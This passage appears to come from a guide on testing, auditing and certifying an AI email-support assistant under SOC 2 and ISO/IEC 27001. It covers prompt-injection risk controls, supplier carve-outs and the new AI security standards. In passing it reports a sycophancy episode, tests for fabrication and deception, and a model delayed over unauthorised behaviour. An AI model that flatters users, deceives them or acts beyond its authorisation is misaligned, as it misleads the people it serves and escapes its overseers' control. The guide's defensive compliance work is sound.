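The average can also hide a failure in one area. Chishti and colleagues therefore group the tests by risk, set a threshold for each group and block the update if any group misses its threshold. When they tried this on seven Claude models, the database and login code stayed stable while output in a required data format often broke. The trial used only 25 prompts, run three to five times each, and they chose the thresholds by intuition. They say nobody yet knows how to measure whether such a test suite covers enough, or how many runs are sufficient.

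*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the kind of outcome version t produces for request x, such as answering, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. D is the share of requests for which the outcome differs between versions. Suppose 25 out of 1,000 test emails no longer lead to a refund request and 15 others now do. D is then 4%, although the total number of refund requests has fallen by only ten. The 15 new refund requests are the ones to read first.

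D doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement. It also misses changes in content, such as a draft that now promises 90 days for returns instead of 30, so *RADE* pairs it with correctness checks. Running the old version twice shows how much of D is random variation.

The regression suite and the permission tests should run on every change because they take few resources to run. A new model version needs the full plan, including attacks that the engineers haven't seen, because an attack that failed against the old model may work against the new one. *RADE* likewise recommends testing each update on a fresh set of requests as well as the fixed one.

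### What companies publish about their own reviews

Microsoft's process starts much like the screening and full assessment described earlier. Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software sends them the requirements that apply. Nearly 2,500 generative AI releases went through this between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 450 cases went to a separate Sensitive Uses team, which reviews systems that could affect people's legal status or life opportunities, injure them or restrict their human rights. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing with the OECD says the company's impact assessments also prompt teams to think about "unsupported uses", which are foreseeable uses they didn't design or evaluate the system for. Sorting job applications would be an unsupported use of the example assistant.

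Microsoft requires its teams to document the residual risk of applications it buys from others and the reasons for going ahead. It also says the developers of an agent on its website halt deployment if automated tests show that the agent falls short of the required quality.

Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 2,500 releases its reviewers refused or delayed, so a reader can't tell how often a review changes anything. It also omits pass marks and attack success rates. It says Copilot Cowork's tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks, but doesn't give a figure or say what the comparison was. A manual check of more than 2,000 images from a new image model found "a very small number" that were potentially harmful. That could mean two images (about 0.1%) or 20 (about 1%), and a customer might accept only the lower rate.

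GitHub publishes much less. Its short statement about its impact assessment and other reviews includes no date, product version or result. GitHub refers readers to Microsoft's transparency report for a case study of how GitHub managed Copilot's risks, but the Copilot case study in the 2026 edition is about Microsoft's engineers using the tool.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about particular failures than Microsoft has about its reviews, though mainly after users had noticed the failures. OpenAI also said that, until the sycophancy episode, it used its tests for fabricated output and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

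Both companies have since delayed models before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The case shows that an internal objection can delay a launch, but Jain doesn't say in this statement where the bar was or how far the model fell short.

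On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Only Anthropic can judge whether it has met that condition.

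## Bringing an AI feature into a SOC 2 report

A company that wants an outsider to check how it runs an AI feature can include the feature in its SOC 2 report. The company chooses which categories of the trust services criteria to cover, adds the feature to the system description, sets out what it relies on suppliers and customers to do, and designs its controls. An accountant then tests the controls. If the company already has a report on the rest of its product, it normally extends that report.

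Most of the material for the SOC 2 report should exist by the time of release. The component inventory and data-flow diagram supply much of the system description, and the release record supplies evidence that people carried out the controls. The diagram is also useful to the auditor on its own, because the 2022 points of focus call for accurate network and data-flow diagrams, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*.

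### Choosing the categories

The auditor judges controls against the company's own commitments to its customers, so the company should start from what it promises in its contracts. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, counts 61 criteria in the current version, more than half of them in the compulsory security category. For the example assistant, the choice might look like this:

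| Category | Number of criteria | A promise to shops that would bring it in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | 33 | None needed, as the category is compulsory |
| Availability | 3 | If the model's supplier has an outage, emails return to the employees' queue within ten minutes |
| Processing integrity | 5 | The assistant pays at most one refund per order |
| Confidentiality | 2 | No shop can see another shop's records |
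| Privacy | 18 | The company handles requests from shoppers who want to see or correct their data |

The company might choose the security, confidentiality and processing integrity categories, which together contain 40 criteria. It could reasonably leave out privacy, because the shops handle shoppers' requests themselves and the confidentiality category already covers the promise to keep each shop's records separate.

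Processing integrity comes closest to covering whether an AI feature works. It concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, but only as far as the company's objectives require. If the company promises "draft replies for an employee to review", a draft that invents a 90-day return period doesn't break the promise, as long as an employee can review it. The auditor would have much more to check if the company promised that at most one draft in 1,000 would contradict the shop's help page. The company's lawyers will probably advise against making that promise, since every shop could then hold the company to the figure.

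### Writing the feature into the system description

The AICPA has separate rules for the system description that management writes, currently the *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025), which include implementation guidance from 2022.

The description of an AI feature is more useful if each sentence is a factual claim that the auditor can compare with the code, the settings or a contract. For example, a company could write: "The assistant reads incoming email, retrieves the sender's orders, drafts replies and requests refunds of up to $100. A shop employee must confirm each refund. A supplier hosts the language model and keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days." If refunds of under $20 go through without confirmation, the auditor should object to the description. If the company writes only that its platform "uses artificial intelligence to help support teams respond faster", a shop that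 reads the report can't tell whether it covers the assistant or what the assistant can do.

The entry should also name any AI features that the report leaves out, such as one still in preview. A company may also use AI that its customers don't see. The accounting firm KPMG's list of places where AI can matter to a SOC examination includes the service itself, its suppliers, control operation, development and monitoring. If the software company uses a model to decide which security alerts an engineer sees, the monitoring control depends on that model, and the description should mention it even though no shop uses it.

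The 2022 guidance also clarified what a company should disclose about its risk assessment. Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023) lists three things: risks that could significantly affect the company's ability to meet its commitments, any part of the assessment a third party carried out, and how the company assesses and reduces risks from suppliers. For the assistant, the first would include undeserved refunds and leaked addresses, and the second an outside firm's attack tests. The company doesn't have to publish its whole risk register, and a shop that wants the attack success rate will usually have to ask for it.

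If a feature is added partway through the reporting period, the system description needs to give its start date. Suppose the report covers January to December and an AI assistant became generally available on 1 October. The auditor then has three months of evidence about the assistant and 12 about everything else, but the report's cover shows only the 12-month period.

### The model supplier and the carve-out

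A subservice organisation is a supplier whose controls a company relies on to meet the SOC 2 criteria. The model's host is one because it receives every email the assistant reads and stores the text for 30 days, so the company can't keep its promise of confidentiality unless the host protects that text. If the company instead downloaded an open-weight model and ran it in its own cloud account, the cloud provider would still be a subservice organisation, but the model's developer wouldn't be, because it would never receive the emails.

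The company can report on a subservice organisation in two ways. Under the carve-out method, the description states what the supplier does and which controls the company assumes the supplier has, but the auditor doesn't test those controls. Under the inclusive method, the description also covers the supplier's relevant controls, and the auditor tests them along with the company's own.

| | Carve-out | Inclusive |
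| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's controls in the description | Only the kinds of control the company assumes | The actual controls |
| Who tests them | The supplier's own auditor, if it has one | The company's auditor |
| What the supplier must do | Usually share its own SOC 2 report | Open its records to the auditor and sign its own written assertion |
| What a shop must read | Both reports | One report |

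The inclusive method gives a shop more information in one document, and it is more practical when both companies belong to the same corporate group. But a supplier with thousands of business customers is unlikely to let each customer's auditor examine its controls, so a company that builds on a large supplier's model will probably have to use a carve-out.

A company's promises about an AI feature can depend on its supplier's controls, as with GitHub's Copilot. In December 2023, GitHub said that Copilot sent each prompt from the programmer's computer to a GitHub server, which forwarded it to a model on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. GitHub promised business customers that it never stored prompts and discarded them once Copilot had returned a suggestion. GitHub's auditor could check whether GitHub's server stored prompts, but checking what happened to them inside the Azure service would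 have required evidence about Microsoft's controls, even though Microsoft owns GitHub.

A carve-out doesn't release the company from the criterion. Moss Adams notes that when a supplier does all the work for a criterion, the company should explain how it meets the criterion through the supplier rather than mark it "not applicable". The company therefore needs a control over the supplier. Once a year, someone could read the supplier's SOC 2 report and check that it covers the service the company uses, because a supplier may sell a consumer chatbot and a service for developers on different terms. The reviewer should also follow up any failures listed in the report and confirm that the contract still forbids training on the shops' emails.

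The supplier's report may contain its own carve-out, for example for the data centres it rents. A shop that wants evidence about everyone who handles its emails could have to read three reports, with different dates and probably from different auditors.

### What customers must do themselves

A company can meet some criteria only if its customers carry out certain controls themselves. The system description lists these as complementary user entity controls, where "user entity" means a customer. A typical one is to remove a former employee's account promptly, because the software company has no way of knowing when a customer's employee leaves.

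For the example assistant, the list might include:

- confirm a refund only after looking at the order and the photograph
- review the shop's own instructions to the assistant, of up to 2,000 characters, before saving them
- keep job applications out of the inbox the assistant reads
- tell the software company the same day if a draft contains another shopper's details

The auditor checks that the description includes the shops' duties that the company's controls depend on, but doesn't check whether any shop performs them. This matters for refunds because the company released the assistant on the condition that shop employees would confirm each one. The auditor can test whether the code ever pays a refund without a click, but the report doesn't cover whether employees look at the photograph first or click through 80 requests in ten minutes. A SOC 2 opinion therefore doesn't support the earlier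 estimate that employees catch nine in ten undeserved refunds.

Copilot also has such settings. In the December 2023 version, a customer's administrator decided whether to turn on a filter that suppressed suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. GitHub protected customers against copyright claims over unmodified suggestions only if the filter was on. A customer that never changed the settings would have had neither the filter nor the protection, even if GitHub ran its own controls well.

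### Mapping controls to criteria

The current criteria have no category for AI, so the company has to place AI risks under general headings, as Baker Tilly recommends. The codes below come from the 2017 criteria. "CC" stands for the common criteria, which make up the security category, and "PI" stands for processing integrity.

| Area | Control for the example assistant | How an auditor could test it |
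| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment (CC3) | Before each release, the team updates the risk register and the head of security signs the decision | Compare the dates of releases, registers and signatures |
| Access (CC6) | Each shop has its own service account; only four engineers can edit the system prompt | Request one shop's record through another's account; compare the list of editors with the staff list |
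| Monitoring (CC7) | Code switches off refunds at 700 requests a day and alerts the engineer on call | Inspect the setting, trigger it in a test copy and read the records of past alerts |
| Change management (CC8) | Any change to the model version, settings, system prompt or tools needs a regression run and approval from someone who didn't make it | Sample the changes and look for both |
| Suppliers (CC9) | A security engineer reviews the model supplier's SOC 2 report and contract terms every year | Read the review and check what the engineer did about any problems |
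| Processing integrity (PI1) | Code checks that an order exists, belongs to the sender and has had no refund; each week an employee compares 100 drafts with the help pages | Submit a second refund on one order; sample the weekly comparisons |

An auditor can often test a control in code, such as the $100 cap, with one trial if nobody has changed the code. For a control that people perform, such as the weekly comparison, the auditor needs a sample from across the period, because an employee may do it carefully in January and forget it in August.

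Change control should explicitly cover the system prompt. Many companies review every change to their code, but an engineer may be able to edit a prompt on an administration page without anyone else seeing the change. According to Wolf & Company, the 2022 points of focus include separating duties so that nobody approves or tests their own change. That separation should apply to even small prompt edits, as well as to code.

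Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that points of focus aren't requirements, so the company and its auditor decide whether the controls as a whole materially meet each criterion. This flexibility lets SOC 2 cover newer kinds of products, such as AI features. It also means that two companies with the same feature can have very different controls for the same criterion, so a shop should read the controls and not just the list of criteria.

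### What 25 clean approvals prove

Suppose the assistant had 400 changes in a year to its model version, settings, system prompt or tools. The auditor picks 25 at random and finds that each has a regression run and an approval from a second person. The formula for clean attack tests works here too. The 95% upper bound on the share of changes without a proper approval is

1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 11.3%

So the sample is consistent with as many as about 43 of the 400 changes lacking approval. If the auditor had found one bad approval among the 25, the upper bound would be about 18%. Auditors don't usually present a sample as a statistical estimate, and they also consider other evidence, such as whether the software blocks changes that lack approval. If it does, and the auditor has tested the block, the true failure rate is probably close to zero.

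If there were only 60 changes and all 25 in the sample had been approved, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than five of the 60 lacked approval. But suppose that 58 were prompt edits and two were new model versions. A random sample of 25 would have a one-in-three chance of including neither new version, although those are the changes most likely to alter the assistant's behaviour. A careful auditor would pick both deliberately and sample the rest. If no new version arrived during the period, the auditor can't test how the control works for one, and the report should make that clear.

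An incomplete list of changes can be a bigger problem than a small sample. A list taken from the code repository will omit any prompt edited on an administration page. If the code uses the model's general name instead of a dated version, the list will also omit every change the supplier made by replacing the model. The auditor could examine all 400 entries, find no failures, and still miss an important change. Auditors normally check that a list is complete before they sample from it, and for an AI feature they should ask specifically about prompts and model names.

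Even a perfect record of approvals gives a shop no information about how often injected emails succeed.

### How GitHub brought Copilot into scope

Copilot was on sale long before an auditor reported on it. GitHub made it generally available to individual developers on 21 June 2022 and was selling a version for businesses by February 2023. Its public statements then allow a fairly complete timeline:

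| Date | Copilot's position |
| --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Outside GitHub's SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP Tailored coverage |
| 1 April 2024 | The period for the first Type 2 report begins |
| 9 May 2024 | GitHub's updated ISO 27001 certificate includes Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise |
| June 2024 | GitHub announces a SOC 2 Type 1 report for Copilot Business |
| 30 September 2024 | The Type 2 period ends |
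| December 2024 | The Type 2 report is available, covering Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise |

In December 2023, GitHub said on its Copilot Trust Center page that its existing audits and certifications did not include Copilot. An outside audit firm was doing a gap assessment, which compares a company's existing controls with the criteria before the real audit. GitHub aimed to complete the full audits by May 2024 and planned to cover only the security category in the Type 1 report.

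In the meantime, GitHub offered its enterprise customers an outside firm's penetration test report on Copilot for Business, under a confidentiality agreement. Copilot was also part of GitHub's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws. For a buyer worried about weaknesses in the product itself, the penetration test may well have been more informative than a Type 1 report, because the testers attacked the service.

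GitHub roughly kept to its schedule. The Type 1 report covered code completion in the programmer's editor, and chat in the editor, on the command line and on mobile. GitHub (2024) announced the report as proof that the business version had every control "necessary to protect the security of the service". That somewhat overstates what a Type 1 report shows, because it covers only the design of the controls.

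The Type 2 report was stronger evidence, because an auditor had tested whether the controls worked from April to September. It arrived about two and a half years after general availability for individuals, and at least 22 months after GitHub began selling to businesses. Neither announcement mentions the plan for individual developers, so a programmer who used that plan at work could not assume that the report covered it.

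In its announcement of the Type 2 report, GitHub also promised that regions it had yet to launch for its Enterprise Cloud product "will also be compliant". GitHub may have fully intended to extend its controls to those regions, but no auditor could have tested them before they existed.

The reports came out two to three months after each period ended. The next one, for October 2024 to March 2025, was due in June 2025. GitHub planned to issue bridge letters in January to cover October to December. In a bridge letter, management states whether its controls have changed significantly since the last report. The auditor doesn't test this statement, so customers had to rely on GitHub's own assurance for those months.

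Copilot's case gives other companies a rough idea of the timing. If the example assistant reaches general availability in February 2027 and its controls are running by 1 March, a six-month audit period would end on 31 August and the report might be ready in November. A company that wants a report sooner has to start its controls during the preview. For part of the wait, a company can offer customers a Type 1 report, provided that the sales team doesn't present it as evidence that the controls worked over time.

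None of these reports covered the quality of Copilot's suggestions. The same Trust Center page warned that Copilot might sometimes suggest insecure code, which is compatible with a clean SOC 2 opinion on the service.

### The rules in force and the 2026 drafts

Auditors still use the 2017 trust services criteria, with points of focus that the AICPA revised in 2022. The revision left the criteria unchanged, but EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned that companies might have to change their controls and disclosures. The 2022 text, published a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, doesn't mention prompt injection.

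In late October 2026, the AICPA published a draft of new criteria. It would cut the total from 61 to 50 and the common criteria from 33 to 20. Change management would go the other way, from one criterion to three, which suits AI features because small changes can have large effects on them. AI would get no category or criterion of its own. According to Fitzgerald, the draft adds points of focus on AI to existing topics, and one analysis found AI language in 17 of the 50 criteria. For the example assistant, the most relevant are probably these:

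| Topic in the draft | Proposed criterion | What the company could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI in the risk assessment | CC3.2 | The risk register and the signed release decision |
| AI tools that staff use without permission | CC5.3 | A list of approved tools, and checks that employees don't paste shoppers' emails into others |
| Prompt injection | CC5.6 | Attack tests, and the limits on refunds and lookups |
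| Third-party models and interfaces | CC8.1 | The yearly supplier review and the dated model version |
| AI in inputs, processing and outputs | Processing integrity | The weekly comparison of drafts with help pages |

Other points cover data poisoning, model monitoring, training data, automated decisions, and disclosure that AI generated an output. That disclosure could matter to a shopper, who may not know that a model drafted the shop's reply.

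Fitzgerald notes that guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still being developed. Until it is published, one auditor might accept a written policy on prompt injection while another asks for test results. Fitzgerald works for Secureframe, which sells compliance software and so benefits if companies prepare early. However, Fitzgerald also advises companies to wait for the final text before rewriting their controls.

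The new numbering could confuse readers for a while. Access controls would move from CC6 to CC5, and CC6 would cover system operations, so a company comparing a supplier's reports from two successive years could find the same code on unrelated controls. The AICPA hasn't published an official table matching the old criteria to the new ones.

Comments close on 15 January 2027. Umesh and Fitzgerald both report that, if the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. Companies may adopt them earlier. A report on calendar year 2027 will therefore most likely use the current criteria. The rule for a period from July 2027 to June 2028 is less clear, because the proposed date refers to the start of the engagement, and Fitzgerald expects that accounting firms may interpret this differently for periods that span the change. The company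 should settle this with its auditor in advance.

On 17 November 2026, the AICPA also asked for comments on a proposed update to the criteria for system descriptions (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The 2018 description criteria remain in use for now. Advice written before these drafts can be misleading. For example, a Cloud Security Alliance note from August 2026 gives the impression that no changes to SOC 2 for AI are being considered.

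## Bringing an AI feature into an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

A company can extend its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to an AI feature and reuse much of the material from its SOC 2 report, including the component inventory and the supplier review. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the company decides how to rate its risks and how much risk to accept, then chooses its controls accordingly, whereas a SOC 2 auditor compares controls with the AICPA's criteria.

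### From scope to statement of applicability

The company first sets the scope of its information security management system (ISMS). The scope can cover one product or the whole business, but ISO/IEC 27001 requires the company to consider where its activities depend on other organisations. The example assistant depends on a supplier because it sends every email to the supplier's model. The company can leave the supplier's servers outside the scope, but it must still control the service it buys, for instance through the contract and a yearly review.

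The company then defines a method for assessing risks, including the level of risk it will accept. The method must produce consistent, valid and comparable results, so two assessors who rate the same leak should reach similar ratings. For each risk, the company names an owner, estimates the consequences and a realistic likelihood, and compares the result with the level it accepts.

The standard doesn't set that level. On the five-by-five matrix described earlier, frequent refund fraud and a rare leak of every shop's records both scored 5. If the company accepts any score of 5 or less, it can leave both risks as they are, although the leak costs about five times as much in an average year. An auditor could question whether the method gives valid results, but couldn't cite a limit in the standard that the company had exceeded. It would be safer to add a rule that any risk with the highest impact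 needs treatment whatever its score.

For a risk above the acceptance level, the company might drop the activity, make the failure less likely or less harmful, or share the cost with an insurer. It then decides which controls it needs. It can design them itself or take them from any source, but it must compare them with Annex A, the standard's list of 93 controls, to check that it hasn't overlooked any. Annex A isn't exhaustive, and a company may leave out controls it doesn't need. The list dates from October 2022 and doesn't mention AI, so a company could complete the comparison without noticing that it has no test for prompt injection.

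The result goes into the statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reason for each, whether the company has implemented it, and why the company left out any Annex A controls. Each risk's owner then approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk. The release decision for the example assistant can serve as this acceptance if the risk owners have signed it too.

The required risk assessment covers only the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A leaked address is a loss of confidentiality, and an outage at the supplier is a loss of availability. An invented return policy is harder to classify, because the help page is still correct and only the draft is wrong. Refusing more claims from shoppers who write halting English isn't an information security risk. The company should keep that risk in its own register, but a certification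 auditor has little reason to ask about it.

### The audit cycle

A certification body audits the whole system before it issues the certificate. According to IAS (2021), a US accreditation body, the certification body then checks parts of the system in a shorter surveillance audit at least once a calendar year. The cycle ends with a recertification audit after three years, unless an industry scheme sets a different length.

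Some certification bodies have issued certificates valid for only one year, partly to make sure clients pay for the next audit. European Accreditation's *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) rejects this practice as inconsistent with the three-year cycle.

Auditors look at the boundary of the ISMS, the risk assessment, and how the company's risk decisions lead to its treatment plan and statement of applicability, according to CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*. For the example assistant, an auditor might pick the risk of a leaked address from the register, find the matching control in the statement, and ask an engineer to demonstrate it.

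ISO (2024), which sets rules for certification bodies, gives guidance on reviewing the controls in Annex A. Auditors have less guidance for a control that the company designed itself, such as attack tests before each release. The same document notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", so a company can truthfully mark its attack tests as implemented whatever their results.

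### Adding the example assistant

Suppose the scope on the company's certificate is "development, hosting and support of the customer-support platform". The company could add "including the AI assistant that reads email, drafts replies and requests refunds, using a language model hosted by a supplier". From the longer version, a shop can see that the assistant is in scope and that another company runs the model.

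The component inventory supplies most of the new entries for the asset register, which must name an owner for each asset. The system prompt, the instructions each shop adds, the service accounts, and the stored attacks the team uses for testing are easy to forget because they don't look like databases or servers, but they need owners too. The 90 days of inputs and outputs may be the most sensitive asset, because they bring together emails from every shop.

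The team then rates the new risks. An entry in the ISO/IEC 27001 risk register needs a little more detail than the register the team used for testing. It might read:

| Field | Sample entry |
| --- | --- |
| Risk 14 | An attacker's email makes the assistant put another shopper's address in a draft |
| Information and property at risk | Shoppers' account records; confidentiality |
| Consequence | A stranger learns where someone lives; harm to people 4 out of 5 |
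| Likelihood before treatment | About once in six years, from 2 leaks in 3,000 test attacks and 20 hostile emails a month; 2 out of 5 |
| Score and decision | 8; above the acceptance level of 5, so treat |
| Treatment | Code returns only the account linked to the sender's address, and replies go only to the address on that account |
| Residual risk | A faulty code change removes the restriction; likelihood 1, score 4 |
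| Owner and acceptance | Privacy lead, 3 March 2027; expires after one year or at the next change of tool |

The likelihood is probably too high because it assumes that every hostile email is an attempt to obtain an address. It also assumes that the number of attacks will stay the same, so the company should update the entry once it can get a better figure from the code's record of refused lookups.

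The matching lines in the statement of applicability could be:

| Control | Needed? | Reason | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Yes | Drafts could disclose one shopper's details to another (risk 14) | Implemented in the lookup code |
| Company's own control: attack tests before each release | Yes | Annex A has no specific control for prompt injection | Implemented |
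| 8.30 Outsourced development | No | The company's employees write all its code | Excluded |

Published statements can be much vaguer. Thomas' *Statement of Applicability* (2025) marks threat intelligence, the collection and analysis of information about attacks, as applicable. The stated reason is that the company uses it to strengthen its security and align with the standard. A reader can't tell from this which threats Thomas' staff follow or what they do with the information, though their work may well be thorough.

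### Annex A controls that need rethinking

Five of the Annex A controls concern suppliers and cloud services. One requires the company to monitor and manage changes in a supplier's service, so someone should watch for notices that the model's supplier is retiring a version. Another covers how the company stops using a cloud service. For the example assistant, the company needs to know which model could replace the current one and how to confirm that the supplier has deleted the last 30 days of emails.

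The controls on secure development require security testing but don't specify the tests. A company could satisfy the wording by scanning its code for known flaws, without ever sending the assistant a hostile email. Its development procedure should therefore name the attack tests and permission tests. The team should also protect test data. If a test set is built from last month's emails, it contains real names and addresses, which the team should replace with invented ones.

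Data masking means hiding sensitive details from people or systems that don't need them. Before an email goes to the supplier, the code could remove card numbers and replace the shopper's name with a placeholder, then restore the name in the draft. This works only for details the code recognises. For example, a photograph of a broken lamp may show the delivery label, which a text filter will miss.

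Data leakage prevention also works differently for an AI feature. Ordinary tools look for signs like a file of card numbers leaving the company. A single address in a reply to a shopper looks normal even if it is someone else's, so the filter has to check whether the address belongs to the recipient's account.

Logging can conflict with another Annex A control, which requires the company to delete information it no longer needs. If the company deletes inputs and outputs after 90 days, an auditor in June can't examine what the assistant did in February. The company could keep a smaller record for longer, containing the time, model version, tool request and result of each call but not the text of the email.

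### Internal audit and notice to the certification body

Internal auditors check whether the ISMS meets both the standard and the company's own rules, and whether staff follow it in practice. They must be impartial, so the engineer who built the lookup code shouldn't audit it. Suppose the statement of applicability lists a separate service account for each shop, but the auditor finds that three of 40 shops still use the old shared account. The company has to move those three shops, find out why it missed them, look for similar cases, and check later that the correction worked. Management then considers the audit results when it reviews the ISMS.

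The certification body has authority over any expansion of scope, a general rule set out in *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies. The company therefore can't extend the certificate by rewriting the scope itself. It applies to the certification body, normally with the new scope wording, the updated risk assessment and the statement of applicability. IAF (2024), the accreditation forum's plan for moving to the current rules, lists new requirements on audit time for scope extensions. It makes sense to ask for a date and a price well before launch.

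Contracts normally also require the client to report significant changes. For example, AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate* requires certified organisations to notify AACI of changes that may affect the scope or validity of their certification. AACI, which works in healthcare, then decides whether more audit work is needed. Contracts differ, and a company might think in good faith that a new button in an existing product isn't worth reporting. To avoid a dispute, it can ask the certification body in writing whether adding an assistant that pays refunds counts as a significant change.

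### When nobody tells the auditor

Suppose the company launches the example assistant in February 2027 without changing the scope or telling anyone. The certified scope, "Development, hosting and support of the customer-support platform", includes the assistant because it is part of the platform. The certificate therefore covers a feature that no outside auditor has seen. Sales staff can truthfully tell a shop that the assistant is in the certified scope, but not that an auditor examined it.

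The standard requires the company to do a new risk assessment when a significant change is proposed or happens. Adding an assistant that reads every email and can request refunds is clearly a significant change. If the company skips the assessment, it no longer meets the standard, but its certificate looks the same.

The auditor may find the problem at the next surveillance audit, but could easily miss it. If the auditor picks four of the year's 40 development projects at random, the chance of picking the assistant is 10%. An auditor who asks what has changed since last year has a much better chance of finding it, if the person answering thinks to mention the assistant. If the last audit was in January 2027, the next might not happen until early 2028.

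If the certificate has a narrow scope that lists the company's products by name and omits the assistant, the company can't claim that the certificate covers the assistant. A shop then at least knows that it needs other evidence.

### Published scope statements

AI providers describe their certified scope in different ways. Finseo, whose software helps companies appear in AI-generated answers, announced a certificate in November 2026. IT Business Net's *Finseo Achieves ISO 27001 Certification to Bring Enterprise-Ready Security* (2026) describes the certificate's scope as the development, operation and support of the Finseo platform. Under that wording, a new feature added to the platform would probably be in scope before any auditor saw it.

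In 2024, GitHub announced that its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate included two Copilot plans, which it named. GitHub said the certification showed that it develops and operates both plans with the same security processes as its other products. That describes an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate more accurately than a claim that Copilot is secure would, but those processes may not suit an AI product. The certificate was for the 2013 edition of the standard. Organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, so a buyer should no longer accept a certificate for the 2013 edition.

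A scope statement can also cite a particular version of the statement of applicability. Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023), labelled version 1.5 and dated late 2023, covers customer information in the development, hosting, maintenance, consultancy, sales and support of the company's online software. If a certificate cites a version older than an AI feature, the certification body can't have checked any controls the company added for that feature, even if the scope wording includes the feature.

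### Compared with a SOC 2 report

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is easy to share but contains little beyond its scope, dates and issuer. A SOC 2 report is far more detailed, and companies usually give it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

| | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 Type 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a shop usually receives | A certificate, and sometimes the statement of applicability | A system description, the auditor's opinion, and each test with its result |
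| Basis for choosing controls | The company's own risk method, compared with Annex A | The AICPA's criteria for the categories the company chose |
| Time covered | A three-year cycle with yearly audits | A stated period, often six or 12 months |
| New feature during that time | May fall within existing scope wording | The system description should give its start date |

Suppose an auditor samples 25 changes to the assistant and finds that one lacked approval. In a SOC 2 report, the shop can read about that failure even if the overall opinion is favourable. In an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, the auditor may record it as a minor nonconformity, which the company then corrects. The certificate doesn't mention it, and the company doesn't have to show the audit report to the shop.

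Fixed criteria also make SOC 2 reports somewhat easier to compare. Two ISO/IEC 27001 certificates may rest on different levels of acceptable risk, which neither certificate shows. But a company that uses its own risk method can add prompt injection to its risk register as soon as it learns of the problem, without waiting for the AICPA or ISO to publish anything. A shop can check whether the company did this by asking for the risk entry and the matching line of the statement of applicability.

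### ISO/IEC 27090 and ISO/IEC 27091

ISO and the IEC have begun to fill the gap in Annex A with separate guidance on AI. Their guidance on AI security, ISO/IEC 27090, applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems. Serbia's standards institute lists its publication date as 14 October 2026 in its online catalogue (ISS, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026).

According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It describes each attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and reduce it in about a page. One annex maps attacks to the stages of an AI system's life cycle and to the assets they affect, which could help a company check its asset register. A page on prompt injection isn't enough for a test plan, so the company would still need the attack catalogues and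 contest results described earlier.

On its reference site ISO27001security, the company IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and threats from employees. That focus would leave out the example assistant's invented return policy. IsecT also notes that the standard deals with threats that worry an AI system's owner rather than its users or third parties. Work on the standard began in 2022 and took about four years, while MITRE now updates its catalogue of attacks every month.

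ISO/IEC 27091, on privacy, has not been published yet. ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091* (2026) shows that the final draft was registered for formal approval on 13 July 2026 and lists no later step. *BS ISO/IEC 27091*, the entry from the British standards body BSI, also shows no publication year.

The draft covers privacy risks throughout the life of an AI system. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, a review of an earlier draft, lists attacks such as extracting training data from a model and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was used for training. Suggested measures include limiting access, removing identifying details, and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Most of the training risks for the example assistant currently lie with the model's supplier, but the software company would also face them if it trained a model on employees' edits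 to drafts.

According to the review, the draft is too narrow and doesn't adequately cover, among other things, what a company should do when people whose data helped train a model withdraw their consent and demand deletion. The software company would face this question if a shopper asked it to delete an email already used for training. It should decide how to respond before it starts training, because deleting the stored email doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

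ISO/IEC 27090 and ISO/IEC 27091 give guidance rather than requirements, so a company can't be certified against them the way it can against ISO/IEC 27001. ISO describes ISO/IEC 27091 as guidance, and its overview of the wider family (ISO, 2026) identifies ISO/IEC 27001 as the specification for an ISMS. If a supplier advertises itself as "ISO/IEC 27090 certified", a buyer should ask who issued the certificate and what they checked. Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI.

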